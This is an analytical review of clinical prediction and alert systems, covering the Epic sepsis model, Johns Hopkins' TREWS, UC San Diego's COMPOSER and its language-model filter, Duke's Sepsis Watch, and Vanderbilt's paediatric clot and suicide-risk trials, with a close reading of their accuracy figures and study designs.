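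Part of the rise in AUC from 0.63 to more than 0.80 comes from differences in the patients studied. The newer studies include emergency patients who soon go home, and these are easy to rank as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, they accounted for 68% of visits. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Wong, Currey and colleagues avoided this problem by running both versions of the model on the same patients. The old version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%, and the new one did better at every site.

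At Michigan, the new version did little to help the people checking alerts. In 2021, 17% of patients without sepsis set off an alert, and PPV was 12%. With the new version, at the setting with 60% sensitivity, the figures were 17% and 13%, so a reviewer would still assess about eight patients for each case of sepsis. Sensitivity rose from 33% to 60%, although the two studies defined sepsis differently and the second left out 30% of the cases.

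Those 30% had met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a basic blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that first hour if there is no blood count, because those scores vary too much. Staff had probably recognised many of these patients already, since the criteria require a culture and antibiotics. But a hospital that expects its model to cover 60% of sepsis cases would find, on Michigan's figures, that it covers 42%.

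To count as a Sepsis-3 case, a patient had to have a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so someone whose sepsis nobody treated counts as a patient without sepsis. If the model gave no alert for that patient, the result counts as correct. If it gave an alert and the clinician wrongly dismissed it, the alert may count as a false alarm. A safety check most needs to find the patients whom clinicians and the model both missed, and this method cannot count them. To find them, physicians would have to read a sample of records from untreated patients.

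### Thresholds, muted alerts and who receives them

For the first version, Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan used 6. The new version uses a different scale, and the same score means different things at different hospitals. If each site set its threshold to reach 60% sensitivity, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic suggests 25 as a starting threshold for local testing. At their hospitals, which had not retrained the model, that threshold gave 62% sensitivity and about six false alarms for every true one.

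Wong, Currey and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours, compared with four to eight for each case at any later point in the stay. They recommend muting repeat alerts for a period after each one, such as eight hours. In their simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but it could not make the remaining ones more accurate.

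Muting alerts may also block useful ones. When Tuttle and colleagues counted every prediction separately, the AUC was 0.62, but it fell to 0.53 when they muted alerts for eight hours. They think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, block alerts that would have come closer to its onset. Their study is a preprint, and the fall in AUC may exaggerate the harm, because a clinician who has just had an alert about a patient may keep watching. But if the clinician dismisses that alert and moves on, no new alert will prompt them to check the patient again until the muting ends.

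When the four health systems switched versions, they replaced only the model and kept the same workflow, including who received the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that bedside nurses or team meetings could help sort true alerts from false ones, but they did not test either.

In an earlier randomised trial, published in *Critical Care Medicine*, Tarabichi and colleagues compared emergency patients whose clinicians and pharmacists both got alerts from the first Epic model with patients who had standard care without alerts. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that, with the alerts, patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. Because the other group had no alerts, the trial can't show whether including pharmacists made a difference. But an alert may speed up treatment even when the doctor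 already suspects sepsis, because a pharmacist who gets the same alert can start preparing the drug.

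## Johns Hopkins and UC San Diego: sepsis alerts that a clinician confirms or escalates

Most studies of the Epic Sepsis Model count alerts and cases of sepsis without recording what clinicians concluded about each alert. The sepsis system at Johns Hopkins prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss alerts, so its records show which true and false alerts they dismissed. Patients died less often when clinicians confirmed their alerts quickly, but these may have been the patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise. At UC San Diego, the alert goes to a nurse who decides whether to involve a physician, and researchers there have tested a language model that does some of the reading needed for that decision.

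### How TREWS asks for a verdict

Johns Hopkins introduced TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) at five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, D.C., between April 2018 and May 2019. The preprint *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) examines how clinicians used the system up to March 2020. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2022 as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*. Suchi Saria, one of the researchers, founded the company Bayesian Health, and she, another of the researchers and the university are entitled to revenue from it.

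The model uses laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes, past illnesses, procedures and medicines other than antibiotics. Leaving out antibiotics matters because a doctor's antibiotic order could raise a patient's score in the first Epic model. Some of the doctor's suspicion of sepsis can still affect the score through the notes. Before each hospital started using the model, the team set the threshold so that the model would have caught 80% of that hospital's past sepsis cases.

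A TREWS alert is an icon on the clinician's patient list and doesn't interrupt anyone with a pop-up or a page. At the 285-bed community hospital in the interview study *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient showed two standard signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction.

A physician or advanced practitioner who clicks the icon sees what contributed to the alert, the estimated chances of sepsis and death, and which sepsis treatments the patient has had. The system then prompts the clinician to record whether the patient has sepsis now. The clinician can confirm it, dismiss it or leave the prompt unanswered. A nurse may look at the alert first and pass it on if the patient has signs of a new or worsening infection, or has become confused.

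The reviewer is therefore someone treating the patient, who can examine them before answering. Kaiser's remote nurses have only the record.

### What clinicians confirmed and what they dismissed

TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Clinicians answered 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Henry and colleagues compare this response rate with rates of 6% to 45% for earlier decision-support tools. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they answered.

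| TREWS, April 2018 to March 2020 (some counts worked out from the paper's figures) | Sepsis | No sepsis | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 8,033 | 23,558 | 25% | 82% |
| Alerts that a clinician confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 51% | 55% |

Among the alerts they answered, clinicians confirmed 71% of the true ones and about 25% of the false ones. That doubled PPV, but sensitivity fell by 27 percentage points. The model missed 1,772 of the 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians dismissed about 2,200 more that the model had caught, and left about 400 unanswered. **Clinicians' dismissals account for more of the unconfirmed sepsis cases than the model's misses do.**

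Some patients were treated even though a clinician had dismissed the alert. The question is about sepsis at that moment, so a doctor could correctly answer no for a patient who developed it the next day. Doctors could also treat an infection without recording anything in TREWS. To look for real mistakes, Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts were answered within three hours. These patients had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared, but they got antibiotics within a day and then had a substantial course, normally at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%), although the treating teams soon decided that the patients needed antibiotics.

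The table may make the reviewers look better than they were. As in the Epic studies, the researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders, so if a reviewer wrongly dismissed an alert and the patient went untreated, the alert may count as a false alarm. Successful early treatment can instead make the reviewers look worse than they were.

The figures for TREWS also include patients whose doctors had already acted. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, cite a sensitivity of 71% and a PPV of 16.7% for TREWS among patients not yet on antibiotics. They work on the UC San Diego model, so they have a reason to highlight a competitor's weaker results, but these are the patients for whom an alert can make the most difference.

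### Who answered, and whose sepsis they dismissed

After adjustment for other differences, clinicians in the emergency department were 22% more likely than those on the wards to answer within three hours. Clinicians who had used TREWS recently were also more likely to answer in that time. Clinicians answered faster on the day shift and when the patient was over 70. They were less likely to answer an alert in time when their unit had had many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

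Emergency clinicians and recent users also dismissed fewer true alerts. Henry and colleagues suggest that practice builds trust in the system. But clinicians who like the system will also use it more, so it isn't clear that more practice would change much for a reluctant colleague. Greater trust could also lead clinicians to confirm more false alerts, which the analysis of wrong dismissals wouldn't capture because it covers only patients who had sepsis.

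Clinicians wrongly dismissed more alerts in the evening and overnight. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with sepsis who were younger, lacked the usual symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. This is a weakness in a safety check, because the model is most useful when the symptoms are missing or hidden by another illness. Clinicians then have little besides the score to go on, and they often dismiss the alert.

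The researchers did not measure how many patients got unnecessary antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed 5,256 alerts for patients who did not meet the sepsis definition. Some of these patients will have had infections that needed treatment anyway, but others may have been given antibiotics they did not need.

### Fewer deaths after a quick confirmation

In the other 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper, Adams and colleagues compared deaths among patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with deaths among those whose alert was not. A separate article, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, gives the results for 6,877 patients. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with confirmation within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply that about 14% of patients with prompt confirmation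 died, compared with nearly 18% of the rest.

Every patient in this comparison set off an alert. The difference is in what the clinician did next, and nobody assigned that at random.

Patients whose alerts are quickly confirmed can die less often even if confirmation helps nobody. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis set off an alert, and confirming it has no effect on who survives. Half have an obvious infection, and 12% of them die. The other half have a confusing illness, and 20% of them die. If clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, the confirmed group has 600 patients and 88 deaths, or 14.7%. The remaining 400 patients have 72 deaths, or 18.0%. The gap is 3.3 points, as large as the one Adams and colleagues found.

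Statistical adjustment would remove that gap if the record showed which illnesses were confusing, and to some extent it does. The adoption study had a similar problem when it compared how soon patients got antibiotics, and it lists what went into the adjustment:

- the patient's age, long-term illnesses, severity of illness and sepsis symptoms, and any other diagnosis that could complicate the picture;
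- the shift, and how many alerts and new admissions the unit had recently had;
- whether the clinician worked in the emergency department and had used TREWS before.

This list is fairly thorough, but it can't include anything that nobody recorded. A temperature of 38.1°C looks the same in the data whether the patient was sitting up and talking or grey and shivering. The data also don't show whether a doctor is unusually careful. A careful doctor may answer alerts promptly and also recheck blood pressure, press the laboratory for results and call intensive care early, and any of those other steps could save a patient without the alert having contributed.

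In the adoption study, clinicians dismissed more alerts for severely ill patients, who are more likely to die, which would exaggerate the benefit of confirmation. They also dismissed more alerts for younger patients, who are less likely to die, which would hide some of that benefit. The analysis adjusted for age and severity, which should remove much of both biases.

The comparison group is also hard to interpret because it mixes different kinds of patients. Some had an alert that nobody opened, some had one that a clinician dismissed, and some had one that a clinician confirmed too late. Others may have been so ill that the team started treatment immediately and had no time to respond to the alert. Any deaths among these patients would make slow confirmation look more harmful, even though they were treated quickly.

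The difference in antibiotic timing depended heavily on how patients were grouped. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner, at the median, than patients whose alert was dismissed or not answered in time. This grouping almost guarantees a difference, because a doctor who has just decided that a patient does not have sepsis has less reason to order antibiotics. When Henry and colleagues grouped patients by whether a clinician had answered within three hours, whatever the answer, the difference fell to 1.12 hours. That is probably the better estimate of how much time prompt attention to the alert might save, though attentive clinicians may have ordered antibiotics sooner anyway.

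### Comparisons that do not depend on who clicked

To test the alert itself, researchers need patients who would have triggered it when nobody could see it. Kaiser's team found such patients by calculating scores at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. The Johns Hopkins hospitals also started on different dates, over 13 months, so a similar comparison might have been possible there. It would have included every flagged patient, whether or not a clinician confirmed the alert, and how attentive individual doctors were would have affected the results much less.

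A randomised trial of a different sepsis alert comes closer. The systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial (which randomises groups, not individual patients) at a single centre in Thailand. With a machine-learning alert, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours after arrival, the alert group's share was still about 5.5 percentage points higher.

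The Thai result makes it more believable that sepsis alerts speed up treatment, but the gain was modest and came from a different model in a different health system. The result also can't show how many deaths quicker confirmation prevents at Johns Hopkins, because survival depends on more than early antibiotics.

### The 2026 clearance

In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis product from Bayesian Health, the company with the Johns Hopkins licence. The FDA (2026) calls it the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device and does not mention TREWS in its summary, so the product may differ from the version that Henry and colleagues studied. The cleared device monitors adults throughout their stay, using 115 items from the record, and displays a "Sepsis Risk High" flag.

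The company tested the model on 7,732 visits at four hospitals. A computer set aside visits with no sign of infection and organ damage, and physicians reviewed the rest, along with a portion of those set aside. This is a better way to find untreated sepsis than relying on what doctors ordered at the time.

| Bayesian Health's validation study | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Septic visits with a flag within 24 hours of onset | 79.4% (185 of 233) | 74.2% to 84.6% |
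| Other visits without any flag | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | 88.8% to 90.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | 10.0% to 13.2% |

Before the study, the company set a target that the lower end of the confidence interval be above 80% for each of the first two measures. The model missed that target for septic visits. The FDA still cleared the model, citing its overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags.

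Clinicians would see about seven or eight false flags for each correct one. The ratio is lower when counted by visit, about four flagged visits without sepsis for each one with it, because some patients set off several flags. A flag counted as correct even if it appeared up to a day after sepsis began, when the team might already have started treatment.

The Bayesian Health product was cleared as "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Clinicians use the ImmunoScore once, to help them weigh their suspicion that a patient has sepsis, after they have ordered a blood culture. The Bayesian Health product monitors all patients, so its flags may prompt a doctor to consider a patient she had not been worried about.

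According to the FDA, clinicians must combine the flag with their own assessment when deciding whether a patient has sepsis. The accuracy figures, however, are for the model alone. The company tested whether users understood the software and could operate it safely, but the summary doesn't report how many flags clinicians accepted, how many septic patients they wrongly dismissed or whether fewer patients died.

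### COMPOSER, a model that can decline to give a score

UC San Diego's COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, long-term illnesses and medicines. Singla and colleagues report that its developers tested it on data from 515,720 patients in two US health systems and found AUCs above 0.92. In emergency departments, its warnings came a median of 2.1 hours before antibiotics.

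Unusually, the model checks whether a patient resembles those it was trained on. It uses conformal prediction, which measures how much a new record differs from a set of known examples. If the record differs too much, because of a typing error or a rare combination of illnesses, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of a score.

An indeterminate result sends no alert, which prevents some false alarms. For example, if a nurse leaves a digit out of a blood pressure reading, the model could otherwise produce an alarming score, and someone would have to find the mistake. But an unusual patient can also have sepsis, and if staff take the lack of an alert to mean low risk, they could miss it in the patients the model is least able to assess. Showing staff that the result was indeterminate would reduce this danger.

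When COMPOSER raises an alert, the patient's nurse sees it in the record system and decides whether to escalate it to a physician. Boussina and colleagues compared outcomes before and after two UC San Diego emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, the in-hospital death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, which implies a fall from about 11% to about 9%.

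Shashikumar and colleagues describe COMPOSER's introduction as part of a quality improvement initiative in the emergency departments. The fall in deaths is therefore the combined effect of the model, the nurses' decisions and anything else the initiative changed, and the study had no comparison group that could separate these effects.

A sepsis alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. COMPOSER's researchers define sepsis by a blood culture, at least four days of intravenous antibiotics and signs of organ damage. If alerts prompt doctors to culture and treat more patients with mild illness, some of those patients will be counted as sepsis cases and lower the death rate. Suppose 112 of 1,000 sepsis patients (11.2%) died before the programme. Adding 260 milder cases with a death rate of 2% would lower the overall rate to 9.3% without preventing any deaths. An increase of a quarter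 in recorded cases would be easy to notice, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result, but a smaller increase could explain part of it. Comparing the number of deaths from infection among all emergency patients would avoid the problem.

### What nurses do between the alert and the physician

A nurse who decides whether to escalate an alert needs to read the record, judge whether the alert makes sense and persuade a busy doctor to listen. Nurses do this in Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital's programme. Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of its nurses and seven emergency physicians. Four of the 15 had helped to design the programme.

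Sepsis Watch sorts emergency department patients by their risk of sepsis in the next four hours. Rapid response nurses watch the list from elsewhere in the hospital. When a patient is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis, a nurse reads the record and phones the senior emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that the team orders and completes the standard tests and treatments.

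One nurse said she opened these calls with a detail from the record, such as a cough or a lactate test the team had already ordered, to show that she had looked at the case. Nurses felt uncomfortable judging patients who had just arrived, and often waited for more information to appear in the record before phoning. Waiting probably spared physicians some false alarms, but it used up part of the warning time.

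Physicians were another source of delay. One nurse said it could take an hour or two to get through to a doctor who was resuscitating someone. Another said she would find it hard to tell a doctor to start antibiotics if they had never worked together. Nurses therefore mostly relayed alerts rather than screening them, and their influence depended on the doctor's goodwill.

Physicians were less convinced than the nurses that the calls helped. One complained that Sepsis Watch called an hour after every order for blood cultures, which is another example of the leakage problem. Physicians also mentioned patients who had gone to intensive care without any call. The nurses thought the model was accurate, partly because the programme's managers gave them figures on its success. Several physicians asked for similar feedback, including on cases they had missed and the model had detected.

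The model has since done well in four community emergency departments. Singla and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 205,005 visits there, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.96. These AUCs provide little evidence about whether a nurse's phone call improves on the alert, and a community hospital may have no rapid response nurse free to make the call.

### A language model that reads the notes

Much of a nurse's work on an alert consists of looking through the notes for another explanation. COMPOSER-LLM gives this task to a large language model. Shashikumar and colleagues built it to handle scores near the threshold, where false alarms were common:

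1. COMPOSER calculates a score from 0 to 1. Above 0.75, it sends an alert without consulting the language model. Below 0.5, it sends nothing.
2. Between 0.5 and 0.75, software searches the patient's notes for passages about each of a long list of signs, such as fever, low blood pressure or swelling of the lungs.
3. The language model reads the passages and answers whether the sign is present. It does this three times, and the majority answer stands.
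4. A calculator uses the answers to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can look like it, including heart failure and a blood clot in the lung.
5. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The calculator uses Bayes' rule. For each condition *D* and set of signs *S*, it works out:

P(*D* | *S*) = P(*D*) × P(*S*₁ | *D*) × P(*S*₂ | *D*) × … ÷ P(*S*)

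A condition ranks higher if it is common and people who have it usually show the signs recorded in the notes. Multiplying the terms treats the signs as independent within each condition. But a fever and a fast pulse often occur together, so the calculator can count nearly the same evidence twice.

The team tested the system on past records from late 2023, then ran it silently in two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024. They compared it with the original COMPOSER, which sends an alert at a score of 0.6.

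| | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records, COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Past records, with the language model | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Silent running, COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Silent running, with the language model | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

In a 20-bed unit, the silent-running figures would mean about four false alarms a day instead of 16. Sensitivity stayed the same, whereas it fell when the Johns Hopkins clinicians dismissed alerts. However, the new system started from a lower threshold, which produced extra true alerts to offset any that the filter removed.

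The researchers counted false alarms in a way that favours the new system. They counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the calculator's top five, but counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if severe sepsis came first. If the calculator ranked sepsis third for a patient with heart failure, the live system could alert the nurse, but the study would not count a false alarm. The PPV in practice is therefore probably lower than 58%, and the paper's main text does not report a PPV that uses the same rule for patients with and without sepsis.

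The sensitivity of 70.8% also looks higher than it would across a whole emergency department, because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score had passed 0.5 at some point. Both versions would miss a patient with sepsis whose score stayed below 0.5, but the 70.8% does not count such patients. Like a human reviewer, the language model is given only the notes of patients whose scores are high enough.

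Breaking the job into small questions seems to have helped. When the team asked the language model directly whether a patient had sepsis, sensitivity on past records was 34.4% and PPV 35.1%. They used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model the hospital could run on its own secure system. It is now well behind the best available models, so a newer one might do better at the direct question.

### What physicians found in the false alarms

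Two physicians from the research team read the records of 50 patients whose alerts had counted as false. They agreed that 31 of the patients (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alert. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert.

The paper's abstract goes further and states that 62% had bacterial infections, but the reviewers were asked about suspected infection, not confirmed infection. The system's design also partly explains the result. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, it sends an alert only if the language model finds a suspected infection in the notes, so physicians who read the same notes should often find one too. If the notes already mention a possible infection, the treating team may not need the alert. Reviewers who did not work on the system, and who also checked what treatment each patient had already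 received, would give a better idea of its value.

The same rule could block useful alerts. For example, a doctor might attribute an elderly man's confusion to a new medicine and write nothing about infection. If the man's score is 0.7, the original COMPOSER would alert his nurse, who could then check on him, retake his temperature and ask his family how long he had been confused. With the language model, the alert goes out only if the notes contain enough other clues for the model to identify a possible infection that the doctor has not considered.

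Another result suggests that clinicians add something the language model does not. In silent running without the language model, COMPOSER's PPV rose from 25% to 58% when only patients whose doctors had ordered both a blood culture and antibiotics were counted. Doctors' suspicion alone thus raised PPV as much as the language model did, and the two together raised it to 81%. Some of this increase is automatic, because a culture and antibiotics are part of the definition of sepsis.

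Nurses never saw the alerts from COMPOSER-LLM during the test, so the alerts could not affect their decisions or their patients. In a live trial, nurses could receive filtered alerts in some weeks and unfiltered alerts in others, in random order. Researchers could then compare how many septic patients were brought to a physician under each arrangement, and how soon.

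## Vanderbilt: alerts that clinicians could decline

At UC San Diego, a nurse decides whether a sepsis alert reaches a physician. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran two randomised trials in which the treating clinicians could decline the advice they received. In one, a specialist phoned the team to recommend a drug that prevents blood clots. In the other, an on-screen message suggested assessing a patient's suicide risk. Clinicians accepted the advice less than half the time in both trials.

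### A specialist's advice on blood clots

Few children develop a blood clot in hospital, but treating a clot usually takes about three months of twice-daily injections, according to Vanderbilt Health. Small doses of heparin, a drug that slows clotting, can prevent clots but can also cause bleeding. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could help doctors choose which children should get preventive treatment. The trial, called CLOT, ran from November 2020 to January 2022 and covered 17,427 hospitalisations of patients under 22.

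1. When a doctor admitted a patient, software assigned the patient at random to the programme or to usual care.
2. A formula estimated the patient's chance of a clot at admission and again every day. It used 11 items from the record, including age, cancer, surgery, earlier clots and whether the patient had a central line (a tube into a large vein).
3. On weekdays, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) read the records of programme patients whose estimated chance was 2.5% or higher, looking for reasons not to give heparin.
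4. If heparin seemed suitable, the haematologist phoned or visited the treating team to recommend it. The team did not get the score but could ask what had raised it.
5. The team decided, and the researchers recorded the reason for any refusal.

Earlier trials in adults at Vanderbilt had used on-screen alerts. According to the protocol for the paediatric trial, *Use of a real-time risk-prediction model to identify pediatric patients at risk* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2022), paediatricians doubted anyone would follow such advice without hearing from haematology first, so the researchers had a haematologist speak to each team directly.

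The model was accurate in the usual-care group, where the programme's advice could not affect the results. Its AUC was 0.80, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90%. Its PPV was only about 5% because clots are rare.

### Where the clots occurred

Clots developed in 77 of 8,717 hospitalisations in the programme (0.9%) and 58 of 8,710 with usual care (0.7%). The difference of 2.2 more per 1,000 with the programme (95% confidence interval 0.4 fewer to 4.8 more) could be due to chance. Use of preventive drugs rose only from 1.8% to 2.7%.

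The researchers tracked bleeding only in the 74 patients who started heparin on their advice. Three had minor bleeding and none had major bleeding. The study has no bleeding rate for the usual-care group for comparison.

| Patients at or above the 2.5% threshold | Patients | Clots | Share with a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 932 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Programme, no recommendation made (own calculation) | 687 | 55 | 8.0% |
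| Programme, team declined heparin | 213 | 9 | 4.2% |
| Programme, team started heparin | 74 | 7 | 9.5% |

Haematologists did not review the records of 484 of the 687 patients without a recommendation. Walker and colleagues attribute this to the lack of reviews at weekends and on holidays. Haematologists reviewed the other 203 and decided against heparin because the patients were very premature, were about to have major surgery or go home, had kidney problems, or were at higher risk of bleeding.

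Treating teams accepted 74 of the 287 recommendations (26%). Walker and colleagues think this low acceptance was the main reason the programme failed, but their counts don't support that. Only 16 of the programme's 77 clots occurred in patients for whom a haematologist had recommended heparin. If every team had agreed, and heparin had prevented all 16, the programme group would still have had 61 clots, three more than the usual-care group. **Most of the clots occurred in patients whose doctors never received a recommendation to refuse.**

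### Why the clot rate did not fall

The programme reached too few patients to have a large effect. The team designed the trial to detect a fall in clots from 10 to about 6 per 1,000, or roughly 30 fewer clots in a group of 7,500. But only 74 patients started heparin because of an alert. Even if their risk of a clot without treatment was 10% and heparin halved it, the drug would have prevented about four clots.

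Reviewing every flagged patient and following every recommendation would have helped, but probably not enough. If haematologists had reviewed all 974 flagged patients and recommended heparin as often as they did for the 490 they saw, they would have made about 570 recommendations. At the clot rate of flagged patients in usual care, these patients would have had about 31 clots. A drug that halved the risk would have prevented about 15 of them, half the reduction the trial was designed to detect.

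Heparin may also have worked poorly. Walker and colleagues suggest that the dose was too low for clots around central lines. The results can't show whether heparin worked, because teams chose whom to treat. Patients who started heparin had more clots than those whose teams declined it, but their peak scores were also somewhat higher (median 9.0% versus 7.9%). After adjustment for the score, neither group differed clearly from usual care. There were seven clots in 74 patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

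Clots were rarer than the team had planned for, at 6.7 per 1,000 with usual care. A trial with too few events can miss a real benefit, but here the confidence interval includes no reduction larger than 0.4 per 1,000, a tenth of what the trial was designed to find. The small numbers also make it hard to tell whether the programme group's excess was real. Doctors who had been warned about a patient may have ordered more scans and so found more clots.

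Usual care seems to have left room for the programme to improve it. The hospital had no general protocol for preventing clots. Even if all 154 usual-care patients who got preventive drugs had been above the threshold, they would make up only 17% of the flagged group. But the same doctors treated patients in both groups, so they may have applied the haematologists' advice to usual-care patients. They may also have taken out central lines sooner or got patients moving earlier, which the trial did not measure.

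### Whether the refusals were mistakes

Some teams that declined heparin said that the patient was about to go home, that the central line would probably come out within a day, or that another specialist had objected. Several teams worried about bleeding. Walker told Vanderbilt Health that teams declined mainly because they believed the patient didn't need the drug. She also said that some services had announced they would never follow the recommendations.

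Some of these refusals look sound. The haematologists did not recommend heparin for patients they expected to leave within 24 hours, so a team that had just learned of a discharge was applying the same rule with newer information. Taking out a central line also removes one of the main risks. But a service that refuses every recommendation in advance is not using clinical judgment about the individual patient.

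Of the 213 patients whose teams declined, nine (4%) had a clot. That rate was no higher than among flagged patients in usual care, although nine clots are too few to rule out some harm. The case for giving heparin was not strong either. *Venous Thromboembolism in Neonates, Children, and Adolescents*, a 2026 review, reports that the reasons for preventive treatment in children without an earlier clot are not well established and that the evidence is limited.

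Walker and colleagues cite earlier research in which serious bleeding was unlikely. Their own trial is too small to confirm this. None of 74 patients had major bleeding, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, which is close to the clot rate among patients whose teams declined. A doctor who weighed the two risks and refused was not obviously wrong, so the 26% acceptance rate measures how often the haematologists persuaded a team, not how safe the teams' decisions were.

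### Asking patients and scoring their records

Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model uses diagnoses, medicines, past visits, demographics and the poverty of the patient's neighbourhood to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues tested it on 77,973 patients in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021). Nurses at the hospital also screen many patients face to face, asking up to six questions from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, beginning with whether the patient has wished to be dead.

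*Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on 120,398 visits by adults, mostly to the emergency department, inpatient wards or day surgery. The model ran without showing clinicians its predictions. Of these visits, 205 were followed by a recorded suicide attempt within 30 days.

| Predicting an attempt within 30 days | AUC | Sensitivity, top 5% cut-off | PPV, top 5% cut-off | Sensitivity, top 10% cut-off | PPV, top 10% cut-off |
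|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.73 | 17% | 0.6% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Screening answers alone | 0.82 | 73% | 2.5% | 77% | 0.5% |
| Both, combined in several ways | 0.88–0.89 | 70–76% | 2.3–2.6% | 78–80% | 1.3–1.4% |

The combination had the highest AUC, but its benefit would depend on how many patients a hospital can follow up. At the top 5%, it did no better than the screening answers alone. At the top 10%, it had nearly three times the PPV of the screening answers and slightly higher sensitivity.

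Much of that improvement comes from breaking ties. Most patients answer no to the questions, so screening alone cannot rank them. When the researchers used only the screening answers, the cut-off meant to select the top 10% of visits selected about 24%. Adding the model lets a hospital rank the patients who deny suicidal thoughts, some of whom are at high risk.

There were 514 suicide attempts within 180 days. Screening alone placed 237 of them in its highest-risk group, and the model alone placed another 73. A quarter of those 73 were by patients with no earlier diagnosis of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 7% of the 237. As in Toronto, each method found patients the other missed, but here face-to-face screening found far more than the model.

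Staff acted on the screening answers, so any attempts they prevented would make screening look less accurate than it was. Wilimitis and colleagues also point out that their results don't show how well screening would work if nurses questioned only patients the model had already flagged. Vanderbilt's next trial used the model this way, to prompt an assessment.

### A pop-up or an icon

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in outpatient neurology clinics that did not screen every patient for suicide risk. The model scored patients when they checked in. At 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), the score was 2% or higher, and software then randomly chose how to tell the clinician.

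In 289 visits, a window popped up and interrupted the clinician. In the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician could open the same window by hovering over them.

| | Pop-up | Side panel only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 42% (121 of 289) | 4% (12 of 307) |
| Clinician recorded an assessment | 22% (63 of 289) | 4% (11 of 307) |

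In the first result, clinicians with the pop-up chose to assess patients about 11 times as often as those without it. Walsh and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold difference, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

In nearly half of the cases where clinicians responded to a pop-up by choosing to assess the patient, the notes contained no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without writing anything down, and others may have clicked the option only to close the window. A hospital that counted only clicks would report an assessment rate of 42%, even though its notes contained an assessment in 22% of cases.

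The year before, clinicians in the same clinics had recorded an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. The 4% rate with the side panel suggests that the panel led to few or no extra assessments. The lower rate doesn't show that the panel discouraged clinicians from recording them, because other things may have changed between the two years.

The clinics needed five or six pop-ups for each extra recorded assessment. That may be acceptable when interruptions are rare. The 71 clinicians got an average of about four pop-ups each over six months, so they had little chance to develop alert fatigue. A hospital doctor who gets several alerts in a shift may respond much less often. The outpatient clinicians were also at a scheduled appointment with the patient, while a doctor on a ward may get an alert when busy with someone else.

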